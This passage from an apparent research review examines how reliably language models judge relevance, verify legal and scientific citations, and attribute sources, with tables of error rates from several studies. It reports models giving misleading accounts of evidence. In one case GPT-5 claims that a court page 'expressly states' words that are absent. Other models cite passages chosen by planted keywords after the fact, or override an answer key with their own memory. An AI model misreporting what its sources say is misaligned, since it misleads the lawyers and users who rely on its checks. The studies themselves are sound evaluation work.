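*LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) found the opposite problem in two of the three models it tested. The study used 120 queries and a large set of Wikipedia articles from INEX, a project that evaluated search systems. INEX's human assessors had highlighted all the relevant text in each article. The models received the query, a longer description of what the searcher wanted, and the whole article, and classified the article as relevant or not.

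The error rates below follow from the accuracies that Saha and colleagues report for the 2009 and 2010 query sets. The false acceptance rates are for irrelevant articles that search systems had ranked in the top 100.

| Model | False acceptance, 2009 and 2010 | False rejection, 2009 and 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70%, 70% | 10%, 6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22%, 20% | 39%, 28% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19%, 17% | 43%, 36% |

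Saha and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more conservative. They treat GPT-4o-mini as the most advanced of the three, but OpenAI released it about nine months before GPT-4.1-mini and in the same month as Llama 3.1 8B. OpenAI also doesn't publish the sizes of its models. Two GPT models were much stricter than one small open model on this task, which is weak evidence for a general trend.

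Article length may explain some of the false rejections. The longest relevant article in the 2009 set is about 160,000 bytes long, and the relevant part can be a small fraction of an article. In a second task, Saha and colleagues asked models to copy out the relevant text from articles that people had judged relevant. With one set of worked examples in the prompt, people had highlighted on average only 52% of the text Llama copied from the 2009 articles, and 58% of the text GPT-4.1-mini copied. This share tended to be lower when little of the article was relevant. A correct verdict of "relevant" therefore doesn't show that the model has found the right passage.

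Saha and colleagues also dispute that matching words explain false acceptances. For each irrelevant article in the top 100, they compared Llama's estimated probability of relevance with the article's BM25 word-matching score. The rank correlation was 0.26 for 2009 and 0.28 for 2010, which they consider too weak to support the finding of Alaofi and colleagues.

The two results are compatible. The correlation is small, but it is positive in both years. Search systems had already ranked these articles highly, so most of them probably matched the query's words fairly well, and a factor that varies little within a sample tends to correlate weakly with anything else. The correlation also measures how much of the variation in scores goes along with word matching, while an insertion experiment measures how one passage's score changes when only the words change. Adding a query can therefore raise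 a score even if other features explain most of the differences between articles.

### What model size and prompt explain

Bigger models are not reliably harder to fool. In three of the four model families that Alaofi and colleagues tested, the larger model gave higher scores than the smaller one to random strings containing the whole query. GPT-4 averaged 0.37, compared with 0.09 for GPT-3.5-turbo, and Llama 3 70B averaged 0.69, compared with 0.27 for the 8B version. Claude 3 Haiku also did better than Opus, but a fifth of its outputs were unusable. On real irrelevant passages, Opus and Command-R+ did better than their smaller counterparts, while GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B did slightly worse. The two most resistant models in the goldfish experiment were the largest of the four, but each came from a different developer, so training could explain the result just as well as size.

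The results depend a good deal on the prompt. Besides the basic prompt, Alaofi and colleagues used a "rationale" prompt, which asks for an explanation before the score, and a "utility" prompt, which asks how useful the passage would be to someone writing a report. The next table gives approximate false acceptance rates on the unaltered passages, calculated from the published precision and acceptance figures. A false acceptance here is a score of 2 or 3 for a passage that NIST scored 0 or 1.

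| Model | Basic | Rationale | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-R+ | 76% | 57% | 69% |
| Llama 3 70B | 48% | 42% | 53% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46% | 31% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 35% | 15% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 20% | 23% |

Asking for an explanation lowered the rate for every model except GPT-4o, but GPT-4's false rejections rose from about 11% to 38%. The prompt had made GPT-4 stricter overall, so its lower rate doesn't show that it got better at telling answers from mentions.

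The utility prompt produced the most false acceptances in four of the five models, possibly because of its wording. The version in Alaofi and colleagues' appendix includes an instruction to use the higher scores if the page "is primarily about the topic" or contains vital information about it. A model that follows this instruction will accept some passages merely for being on topic. But comparing the three prompts can't isolate the effect of this instruction, because they also differ in other ways. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, found that even simple paraphrases of a prompt changed LLM labels unpredictably.

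GPT-4's results with the utility prompt also show that a test on gibberish can reveal little about ordinary passages. Compared with the basic prompt, the utility prompt led GPT-4 to score fewer of the random strings containing the query above 0 (11% rather than 30%), but to wrongly accept more of the unaltered passages. Rejecting a query surrounded by nonsense is easier than rejecting a coherent passage on the right subject.

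### Relevance and support

The experiments on LLM judges all concern relevance to a query, which is a looser standard than support for a claim. For example, a passage that says the Orrin Bridge opened in 1934 deserves a 3 for relevance to the query "When did the Orrin Bridge open?", but a verifier would be wrong to accept it as support for the claim that the bridge opened in 1931. The error rates above therefore can't be used to estimate how often the same models would misjudge support.

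The insertion test also needs a change before it can apply to claims. Inserting a question adds no evidence, because a question asserts nothing. But if a researcher inserted the sentence "The Orrin Bridge opened in 1931", the passage would state the claim, and a verifier would be right to accept the claim under the "according to" test. The inserted text has to contain the claim's words without asserting the claim, as the list of goldfish words does for a query and the paint passage does for the year 1931.

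HANS is closer to the verifier's task because it tests whether a model can tell if one sentence entails another. But the models that failed it date from 2019 or earlier, and its sentence pairs are much simpler than a cited web page. The relevance studies used later models, but none tested a leading model from 2026. Their altered passages are also easier to reject than many real ones. For instance, a legal citation to the wrong page of the right court opinion leads to coherent text about the same case, with no stray question to reveal the error.

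## Experiments that keep the topic and remove the evidence

When American lawyers cite a court opinion, they sometimes also give the page that supports their point, because one opinion can deal with many questions. If someone changes only the page number, the citation still names a real case about the right dispute, but the new page usually doesn't support the claim. Verma tested LLM judges with citations altered in this way. The alteration removes the evidence but keeps the topic, unlike keyword insertion, which adds matching words to a text without evidence.

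### Right case, wrong page

The citations come from CLERC, a collection of federal court opinions, and BriefMe, a collection of the written arguments (briefs) that lawyers submit to the Supreme Court. Verma kept the citations that directly support a legal claim, 2,064 in the opinions and 442 in the briefs, and altered them in three ways:

1. Replace the cited case with an unrelated one.
2. Replace it with another case that the same document cites. This works only for the opinions, because BriefMe lacks the preceding paragraphs.
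3. Keep the case and change the page, for example from "500 U.S. at 105" to "500 U.S. at 112".

The judge receives only the cited page when a citation names one, and the whole opinion otherwise. Most citations don't name a page, so the wrong-page test uses fewer items than the others, probably about 100 for the briefs.

The fourteen model configurations were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4 with and without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro. All are older than the leading models of late 2026. The table gives results for five of the fourteen. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for opinions and the second for briefs.

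| Model | Unrelated case caught | Case from same document caught | Wrong page caught | Valid citations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8%, 99.4% | 91.6% | 60.6%, 79.6% | 34.9%, 50.8% |
| GPT-5 | 99.6%, 100% | 87.5% | 55.5%, 77.0% | 11.6%, 14.4% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 99.8%, 99.4% | 90.3% | 59.8%, 82.0% | 13.1%, 14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2%, 97.2% | 81.2% | 36.5%, 54.0% | 4.1%, 5.4% |
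| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7%, 99.6% | 88.5% | 56.3%, 82.7% | 11.0%, 11.9% |

The false acceptance rate is 100% minus the share caught. In the opinions, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning therefore accepted 0.2% of the citations to unrelated cases, 9.7% of those to other cases from the same document, and 40.2% of those to the wrong page. The closer the cited text was to the right topic, the more often the model accepted it. The other thirteen configurations showed the same pattern.

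On the opinions, extended reasoning helped GPT-5.4 catch 11 percentage points more of the wrong pages and flag slightly fewer valid citations. But newer models were not always better, since GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning caught fewer wrong pages than GPT-5 in both collections.

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors, including wrong page numbers, in excerpts from real appellate briefs. The models they tested had to find the cited opinions themselves. GPT-5, working as a search agent with up to 30 steps per excerpt, caught 52.8% of the wrong page numbers, compared with 83.2% of misstated holdings and 95.2% of quotations with a word or two changed.

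The 52.8% and GPT-5's similar 55.5% on Verma's opinions measure different things. Free legal databases often omit page numbers, and about 20% of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, which kept the agents from locating the pages they needed to check, however well they could read. Only 40.8% of the passages GPT-5 flagged contained a planted error. A Claude Code agent running Opus 4.8 was right in 76.1% of its flags but caught 62.8% of the errors, compared with GPT-5's 84.4%.

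### Quotations that are not on the page

One of Verma's test items concerns the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, under which courts read a company's optimistic forecasts together with the warnings that accompany them. The paragraph quotes an appeals court's remark, in *Rubinstein v. Collins*, that the doctrine "merely reflects the unremarkable proposition that statements must be analyzed in context". The original paragraph then said that *Rubinstein* was citing page 364 of a case about bonds for a Trump casino, and Verma changed the page number to 371.

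Page 371 is about competition among casino hotels in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation anyway. Its rationale attributed to the page an explicit statement that a court must "consider an alleged misrepresentation within the context in which it was communicated", but the page contains no such sentence. GPT-5 may have made it up, or its training data may have included similar wording from elsewhere in the 1993 opinion. The experiment doesn't rule out either explanation.

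For about two-thirds of the wrong pages that GPT-5 accepted, the rationale included a claim that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something absent from it. Verma gives this figure only for GPT-5 and doesn't report the number of rationales behind it. This is worse for a lawyer than a wrong YES with no explanation, because a rationale that seems to quote the page gives the lawyer a reason not to look it up.

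Most of the wrong-page items include a quotation. In 92% of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were not on the substituted page. A simple text search would have flagged nearly all of these. In the other 8%, the words did appear, so GPT-5 may have been right to accept some of them.

A text search would also reject some good citations. The casino paragraph attributes its quotation to *Rubinstein* and cites the casino case only as *Rubinstein*'s source, so the exact words may also be missing from page 364, even if that page supports the point.

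The original prompt may have encouraged some of the leniency. Its first question is whether the cited text addresses the legal issue in the paragraph, which is a question about topic, and it later allows implicit support. But it also includes the guidance that ambiguous or indirect references generally don't count.

### A prompt that asks about the specific page

Verma then tried a stricter, "page-grounded" prompt. It adds these instructions:

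- If the paragraph quotes the source, check that the words are on the page, and reject the citation if they aren't.
- Judge this page, not the case in general.
- Accept the page only if it supports the specific claim, not merely because it covers the same area of law.
- Don't write that the page "expressly states" something unless those words, or a close paraphrase, are there.

The prompt also includes a worked example of a wrong page from the right case, which is one of the test items GPT-5 had failed. Unless Verma removed that item, the prompt contains the answer to at least one test question, but a single item can't explain the size of the improvement.

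Every model caught more wrong pages with the new prompt, with gains of 10 to 28 points on the opinions and 7 to 36 points on the briefs. On the opinions, GPT-5 gained 14.1 points for items with a quotation and 10.5 for items without one, so it was doing more than searching for the quoted words. But every model also flagged valid citations more often, by 1 to 25 points.

Verma concludes that the prompt makes the models "more skeptical overall, not more selective". The published percentages allow a test of this. Signal detection theory has a measure called d′ ("d-prime"), which separates a judge's ability to tell two kinds of item apart from its readiness to raise an alarm:

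d′ = z(share of wrong pages caught) − z(share of valid citations flagged)

Here z(*p*) is the point on a standard normal curve that has a proportion *p* of the area below it. Suppose that a model has some level of suspicion about each citation and flags those above a threshold. If the new prompt only lowers the threshold, both shares rise and d′ stays the same. If the model gets better at telling good citations from bad ones, d′ rises. (This is exact only if the suspicion levels of good and bad citations follow normal curves of equal width.)

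The next table applies the formula to the opinions, with the original prompt's figure first and the stricter prompt's second.

| Model | Wrong pages caught | Valid citations flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6%, 77.5% | 34.9%, 49.3% | 0.66, 0.77 |
| GPT-5 | 55.5%, 68.8% | 11.6%, 16.9% | 1.33, 1.45 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 59.8%, 73.2% | 13.1%, 19.5% | 1.37, 1.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5%, 51.5% | 4.1%, 5.1% | 1.39, 1.67 |
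| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3%, 67.7% | 11.0%, 13.7% | 1.39, 1.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2%, 77.9% | 11.9%, 36.4% | 1.41, 1.12 |

By this measure, 12 of the 14 configurations became more selective on the opinions and 11 on the briefs. Subtracting the share of valid citations flagged from the share of wrong pages caught gives almost the same result: 13 improved on the opinions and 11 on the briefs. Verma's conclusion is right about Gemini 2.5 Flash, which got worse at telling the citations apart in both collections, but wrong about Opus 4.6. On the opinions, the share of wrong pages Opus caught rose by 15 percentage points, while the share of valid citations it flagged rose by only one. Most of the other models became both more sceptical and more selective.

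The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The share of valid citations flagged appears to be calculated over all valid citations, including the many that don't name a page. The new instructions mostly concern single pages, so they may have caused more false rejections among valid page citations than the average suggests. For example, the rule about quotations, if applied literally, would reject even page 364 in the casino example if the quoted words are *Rubinstein*'s own. Some of the changes in d′ are also small enough to be due to chance, particularly on the briefs.

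Opus 4.6 caught fewer wrong pages with the original prompt than the cheaper Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.6, but its d′ on the opinions was higher, at 1.39 compared with 1.08 and 1.28. It seems to have caught fewer because it flagged pages less readily, not because it was worse at reading. GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages in the opinions, but it also flagged a third of the valid citations.

Even a more selective AI judge can give a lawyer a lot of extra work when errors are rare. Suppose a document has 100 page citations and five are wrong. If GPT-5.4 with high reasoning and the original prompt performed as it did on the opinions, it would catch three of the five and flag about 12 good citations. With the stricter prompt, it would catch three or four and flag about 19 good ones.

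### How far to trust the labels

The scoring assumes that every altered citation is wrong, although a neighbouring page of the same opinion may also support the claim. Three legal analysts checked 23 citations from each collection, some original and some altered. On average, they agreed with the assumed labels 88% of the time for the opinions and 84% for the briefs. Individual analysts' agreement ranged from 70% to 96%.

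Suppose, pessimistically, that 12% of the wrong-page citations in the opinions do support their claims. A perfect judge would then flag only 88% of them. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning flagged 59.8%, which would be at most 68% of the real errors, so it would still have missed about a third. On the briefs, GPT-5.4 flagged 82%, and under the same assumption a perfect judge would flag only 84%, so GPT-5.4 could have caught nearly all the real errors there.

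The check also has weaknesses. The analysts saw the whole cited opinion, while the models saw only the page. According to the study's appendix, seven of the ten citations from briefs that all three analysts labelled were swaps for another case from the same document, although the study describes that alteration as impossible for briefs. The check therefore provides little evidence about wrong pages in briefs.

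*Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) reports a similar error rate. Annotators read 250 passages that a program had selected as on topic for a scientific claim but insufficient to support or refute it. In 10.8% of cases, the passage did support or refute the claim, or the example was ambiguous or invalid.

Artificial errors may also differ from real ones. Lawyers and language models misstate what a case held, stretch a narrow ruling or cite a case that a later court has limited, and a random change of page number imitates none of these. Verma ran a small test closer to such mistakes, replacing the cited case with one that it criticises or distinguishes (treats as not applying, because the facts differ). The paper suggests that these substitutions may be even harder to detect than wrong pages, but with the original prompt, every configuration caught at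 least 67% of the substitutions and at most 61% of the wrong pages in the opinions, though each set had fewer than 40 items.

### Deleting a phrase or a sentence

A wrong page differs from the right page in many ways besides its lack of evidence. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) made much smaller changes. They took claims paired with enough Wikipedia evidence to settle them, then deleted from that evidence one sentence or one phrase, such as a date, number or adverb. The remaining text stayed grammatical and on topic.

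In one example, the claim is that a Celine Dion album "was originally released by Atlantic Records". The remaining evidence gives only the album's release date, 2 April 1990. BERT still classified the claim as supported by the evidence.

Atanasova and colleagues tested three similar models, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, each trained on standard fact-checking data. They used only claims that all three had judged correctly with the full evidence. After deleting parts of the evidence, they collected 1,000 cases in which all three models still gave a verdict, 1,000 in which all three switched to "not enough information", and 1,000 in which the models disagreed. Annotators then read the shortened evidence.

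When all three models switched, the annotators agreed in 972 of the 1,000 cases that the evidence was no longer sufficient to settle the claim. When all three kept a verdict, the evidence had become insufficient in 430 cases. The models did worst when a sentence was removed. Of the verdicts they kept, 69% lacked sufficient evidence after a sentence was removed, compared with 26% after a phrase was removed. Many claims in the sentence test combine facts from several articles, so the remaining text often gave partial support, like the ribbon passage about the Orrin Bridge.

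These percentages are shares of the verdicts that the models kept, and some of those verdicts were "refuted" rather than "supported", so the percentages are not false acceptance rates. The sampling also depended on the models' own answers. Comparisons within the sample are more informative. When the deletion left too little evidence, the models detected a missing date 63% of the time but a missing adverbial modifier only 21% of the time. ALBERT detected missing evidence most often but did worst when the remaining evidence was still sufficient.

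Small verifiers can fail at this because of the negative examples in their training. Qiu and colleagues trained DeBERTa, another small language model, on several versions of the same data that differed only in their examples of insufficient evidence. They tested it on 54 passages that annotators had confirmed as related to the claim but insufficient:

- after training with a blank or a fixed "no evidence" message, it recognised none of the 54;
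- after training with unrelated passages, it recognised 22% and labelled 57% as support;
- after training with insufficient passages that share many words with the claim, it recognised 69% and labelled 14% as support.

A model trained only on off-topic negatives can do well in training by detecting a change of topic, which doesn't help with a passage on the right topic. The problem also occurred in a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, a general model with 7 billion parameters. Before any extra training, it recognised 96% of the 54 passages, partly because it overused the "not enough information" label. After fine-tuning with the blank examples, it recognised 1%.

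Complete fact-checking systems also do poorly on this label. Pavlíček and colleagues report that in a recent competition on AVeriTeC, the benchmark of real-world claims, no system scored above 0.1 on claims with too little evidence or conflicting evidence.

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied insufficient evidence without deleting anything. They labelled 115 pairs of questions and retrieved texts by whether the text gave enough information for a plausible answer. For instance, a text that mentions where Bob's mother was born isn't sufficient for a question about where Bob was born. They deliberately included insufficient texts that contained closely related material, such as the name in the question.

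The published scores imply the following error counts for 62 sufficient and 53 insufficient texts:

| Method | Insufficient texts accepted | Sufficient texts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example | 4 of 53 | 4 of 62 |
| Entailment model, given the known answer | 3 of 53 | 17 of 62 |
| Search for the known answer's words | 7 of 53 | 15 of 62 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro's false acceptance rate is about 8%, far below the rates for wrong pages in court opinions, even though the model is older than most of those in the legal study. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 18%. The task is also easier in some ways. A missing birthplace is more obvious than a missing step in a legal argument, and Gemini had to find an answer in the text, whereas a citation judge starts with a finished claim and may read the page as agreeing with it.

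A model that can detect when evidence is insufficient may still answer the question. In tests by Joren and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84% of questions with no retrieved text and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%. Some of this drop is appropriate, because many of the texts contained the answer. But when the text was insufficient, the models still often gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

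### Counting one medical trial twice

Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, found a similar gap in medical evidence, where a single clinical trial can lead to several publications. In their experiment, the extra text does support the claim, but it is an error to count it as independent confirmation.

A second trial can support a claim much more than a second report of the first trial. Suppose a claim starts with even odds, and a positive trial is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. One positive trial raises the claim's probability to 80%, and a second, independent one raises it to 94%. A second paper that only reports the first trial's result again should leave it at about 80%.

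One claim in the study is that the drug erenumab reduces the frequency of migraines. The initial evidence is the main report of a trial called STRIVE. The new evidence is either a later analysis of STRIVE or the main report of a separate trial, ARISE. The models did two tasks, in separate calls that shared no context. In the recognition task, they received both new reports and chose the one that added independent evidence. In the verification task, they received the initial evidence and one new report, judged the claim, and labeled the new report as independent corroboration or not.

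GPT-5.5 chose the independent trial in all ten recognition calls for each of three medical claims. But in the verification task, it marked the report from the same trial as independent corroboration in all five calls for each claim. In 45 control calls, where the added evidence was either an exact repeat or absent, it never counted anything as new. Two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Ministral 3 8B, showed the same gap between recognition and verification on some of the claims. Many of their other outputs were unusable.

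The main result depends on three claims. The repeated calls add no further claims and only show that GPT-5.5 answers the same input consistently. The two tasks also had different instructions. The recognition prompt explains that a follow-up report or secondary analysis of the same study is not independent, but the verification prompt, as published, doesn't define independence. GPT-5.5 may therefore have taken "independent" to mean a separate publication, rather than failed to use something it knew.

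Later tests fit this explanation for GPT-5.5. On two further claims, Krishna and colleagues added an instruction to group reports by trial and not to count reports from one trial as separate studies. GPT-5.5's errors fell from four in five calls to none on both claims, and it still gave credit to the independent trial every time. But Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B made the error in every call despite the same instruction, so a missing definition can't be the whole explanation for those models.

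## When the model already believes the claim

Suppose an LLM judge has to decide whether the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is a favourite with photographers at dusk" supports the claim that the tower opened in 1889. The sentence gives no date, but the claim is true, and the judge's training data must have contained it many times. If the judge accepts the sentence, matching words may not be the reason. It may have recalled the date and treated a text about the tower as the source. (The Orrin Bridge can't illustrate this mistake. It doesn't exist, so no model has facts about it to recall.)

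Word matching and memory often lead to the same verdict, which makes them hard to tell apart in ordinary test data. Changing a fact while keeping the rest of the wording separates them. Suppose the judge grades answers to "When did the Eiffel Tower open?" against a reference answer, and a researcher changes the reference from 1889 to 1925:

| Reference | Answer to grade | Right verdict | Judge that matches words | Judge that relies on memory |
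|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 1889 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 1889 | 1925 | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 1925 | 1925 | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| 1925 | 1889 | Reject | Reject | Accept |

The three columns are indistinguishable when the reference is true. When it is false, the judge that relies on memory gets both verdicts wrong, and its error in the last row is a false acceptance.

### Grading against a wrong answer key

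*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on thirteen judges: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, three Llama models (3.1 8B, 3.1 70B and 3.3 70B), and seven Qwen models from the 2.5 and 3 series. The questions came from NQ-Open (real search queries), SciQ (science questions), PopQA (mostly "who" questions) and FreshQA (facts that change at different speeds).

They created wrong reference answers in two main ways. A random swap took an answer of the same type from another question, so Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* became the actor Bing Russell. A plausible swap used a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5, such as that Iceland is made up of "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes".

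Random swaps lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 37 percentage points on NQ-Open and by 49 on SciQ, where it ended at 50%, no better than guessing. Plausible swaps lowered it by 13 and 22 points. GPT-5's accuracy fell by no more than 3 points on any dataset.

Accuracy combines two opposite errors, which the study reports separately in its detailed results. The next table gives six judges' error rates after random swaps, with NQ-Open first and SciQ second.

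| Judge | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.3%, 14.5% | 73.2%, 86.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.9%, 57.9% | 45.7%, 69.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 35.4%, 76.9% | 25.1%, 52.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 5.1%, 8.8% | 45.9%, 81.7% |
| Qwen3 4B, thinking version | 29.3%, 76.0% | 3.8%, 7.3% |
| GPT-5 | 7.4%, 8.2% | 1.3%, 1.2% |

With the original references, none of the six judges had a false acceptance rate above 15% on these datasets. GPT-4o mainly erred by rejecting answers that matched the wrong key, the error Lee and colleagues emphasise. But Qwen 2.5 72B accepted about three-quarters of the SciQ answers that were true and contradicted the reference. The three judges that reason at length before answering (GPT-5 and the two thinking versions of Qwen3) also made most of their remaining errors by accepting answers that contradicted the reference. The two versions of Qwen3 4B made nearly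 opposite errors.

Memory probably explains much of this, but not all. The losses were smaller for fast-changing facts, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly. But random swaps caused larger losses than plausible ones, although both contradicted what the judges had learned, so the absurdity of the reference seems to matter too. A person might well suspect a misprint if an answer key named Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy.

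Lee and colleagues also ran a control in which they took questions where a judge's own answer differed from the original reference and made that answer the new reference. The accuracy gap almost disappeared, which they took as confirmation that conflict with memory causes the failures. The result is less clear than that, because the *original* reference conflicts with memory on these questions, so a judge relying on memory should have done better after the swap, not equally well. Perhaps the judges were unsure of these answers to begin with.

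Prompting helped only partly. Lee and colleagues tested it on GPT-4o and measured how much accuracy the swap cost:

- An explicit order to grade only by the reference reduced the loss from random swaps on NQ-Open from 37 points to 23, and on SciQ from 49 to 34.
- Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss from plausible swaps on NQ-Open from 13 points to 8, but raised the loss from random swaps on SciQ from 49 to 66.

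They read 50 of GPT-4o's explanations for verdicts that went from right to wrong after a random swap. In all 50, GPT-4o overrode the reference with its own knowledge. In the Mowgli case, it wrote that the reference was incorrect, named Shere Khan, and marked wrong an answer that matched the reference exactly.

### Deleting the sentence that the model cited

In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how a model judges a claim as evidence is removed. This is closer to giving the model a passage that is silent about the claim than a short reference that contradicts it. They gave the model a claim and a set of numbered sentences, and it returned a verdict and the numbers of the sentences it relied on. They deleted those sentences, asked again, and repeated this for four rounds. In one example,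 the claim is that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. After the sentence establishing this was deleted, the model kept its verdict and cited another sentence.

On FEVER, a large set of claims paired with Wikipedia evidence, the models kept these shares of their original accuracy:

| Model | After one deletion | After four deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 32% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 22% |
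| Qwen 2.5 32B | 33% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 25% | 2% |

A model that depended entirely on the evidence would fall to zero once all of it was gone. The first column overstates the problem, because several sentences may support a claim and a model may cite only one of them. The second column is better evidence. (Some of the surviving verdicts were "refuted", so neither column gives false acceptance rates.)

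Deng and colleagues attribute the surviving verdicts to memory. Deletion alone can't establish that, because the remaining sentences still mention Queen, and a judge that matches words might respond to those mentions. They also found that, on most of their datasets, deleting evidence moved the internal state of Llama 3.1 8B towards its state with no evidence. But deletion also makes the two inputs more alike, so some movement would occur whether or not the model relied on memory.

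### Attestation bias

An older paper, *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023), separates memory from word matching most clearly. The researchers asked each model, in a separate prompt, whether a hypothesis was true, false or unknown, and compared the hypotheses it held to be true with the rest. One pair had the text "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" and the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas". They replaced the relation in the text with a random one, which gave "George Bush resided in Texas". The names still matched, but the text no longer entailed the hypothesis. In a hand check, about 10% of the altered texts still entailed their hypotheses.

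LLaMA-65B was 1.9 times as likely to accept a random text as support for a hypothesis when it already affirmed that hypothesis. The ratio was 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM-540B. McKenna and colleagues call this attestation bias, because the model is biased towards statements that its training data probably attested.

A second experiment changed the names and kept the relation. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", just as "Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith" entails "Helsinki exports Granny Smith". The two sentences in each pair share as many words as before, so word matching alone would give the same verdicts. But GPT-3.5 recognised 92% of the true entailments with the original names and only 55% with other well-known names. LLaMA fell from 68% to 54% and PaLM from 76% to 52%. Some of the original successes must therefore have depended on who or what the sentences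 were about. Instructing the models to ignore memorised facts changed the results little.

Later researchers have mostly looked for ways around the bias. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) lists two that others had tried on related tasks: using examples with counterfactual facts and replacing names with type labels such as "location". Its own method instead makes use of the bias by having the model write more factual examples of the same inference, which then serve as extra evidence for the original verdict.

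Signs of the same bias appear in complete fact-checking systems. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, studied a system built on Llama 3.1 and varied the prompts that guide its search for evidence. About half of the retrieved evidence was unique to each prompt version, but the verdicts stayed much the same. Without any evidence, Llama still reached a verdict on about half of the claims. The stable verdicts are consistent with the model relying on memory, though different passages can also contain the same facts.

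The instructions determine whether it is an error for a model to use its memory. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) includes a prompt for a verdict based on "the provided information and your internal knowledge", with only "support" and "refute" as options. A model following this prompt can properly ignore a useless passage and answer from memory, but a citation verifier should not, because its task is to judge the passage.

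### Citations added after the fact

Models that write cited answers can make the same mistake in reverse by recalling a fact and then looking for a source to cite. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) call this post-rationalization. They count a correct citation as faithful only if the model had retrieved the document and the document causally affected the claim.

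In their example, a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany. It has one document that gives this fact and another that begins "Berlin has the best night-life". Three things may have happened:

- The model took the answer from the first document and cites it. The citation is correct and faithful.
- The model recalled the answer, noticed that the first document agreed, and cites it. The citation is correct but unfaithful.
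- The model recalled the answer and cites the second document because it contains the word "Berlin". The citation is incorrect, and therefore also unfaithful.

Wallat and colleagues looked for post-rationalization in Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model designed to give cited answers. They had it answer questions from Natural Questions, took a short phrase for which it had given a citation, added the phrase to the end of another document, and asked again. For a question about who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, they added "Carl Weathers" to a text about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model then cited the Nixon text alongside two of the original sources.

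When the phrase recurred in the new answer, Command-R+ cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document came from an unrelated question, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had previously cited it for something else. The paper's summary describes this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, which overstates the result. The experiment measured how often a planted phrase attracted a citation, and many of the original citations may have been faithful.

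Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found lower rates with Qwen2.5-7B. When they planted four words in a relevant but uncited passage, the citation moved there in 9% to 15% of cases on three Wikipedia-based question sets and 3% on one based on web text. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article about Heath Ledger for his role as the Joker. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, it cited the cartoon instead, although the Ledger article was still available. The rates may be lower than Command-R+'s partly because Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence, so the planted passage had to displace the real source, while Command-R+ could add it to a list. Three search agents that other groups had trained from the same Qwen model, with rewards for correct answers, were no better.

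These experiments show that a few matching words can determine which passage a model cites, but not that the answer came from memory. The Qwen model could have read in the Ledger article that Ledger played the Joker and still chosen its citation by matching words. Khan and Bhuyan also raise the possibility that a model that cites the planted words is merely obeying the instruction to answer from the passages.

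### What a verifier cannot see

A verifier that receives only a claim and a source can catch the citation to Berlin's night-life, since that text doesn't support the claim. It can't distinguish the first two cases, because it receives the same sentence about the capital and the same document in both. Making the verifier more capable wouldn't help, because the difference lies in how the writer produced the sentence, which the input doesn't show.

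Someone with access to the writing model can learn more by removing a document and running the model again. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Did the Model Use That?* to test whether models correctly report what influenced them. They gave each model a question with a user's suggested answer, then asked the question four times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model adopted it but gave that answer at most once without it.

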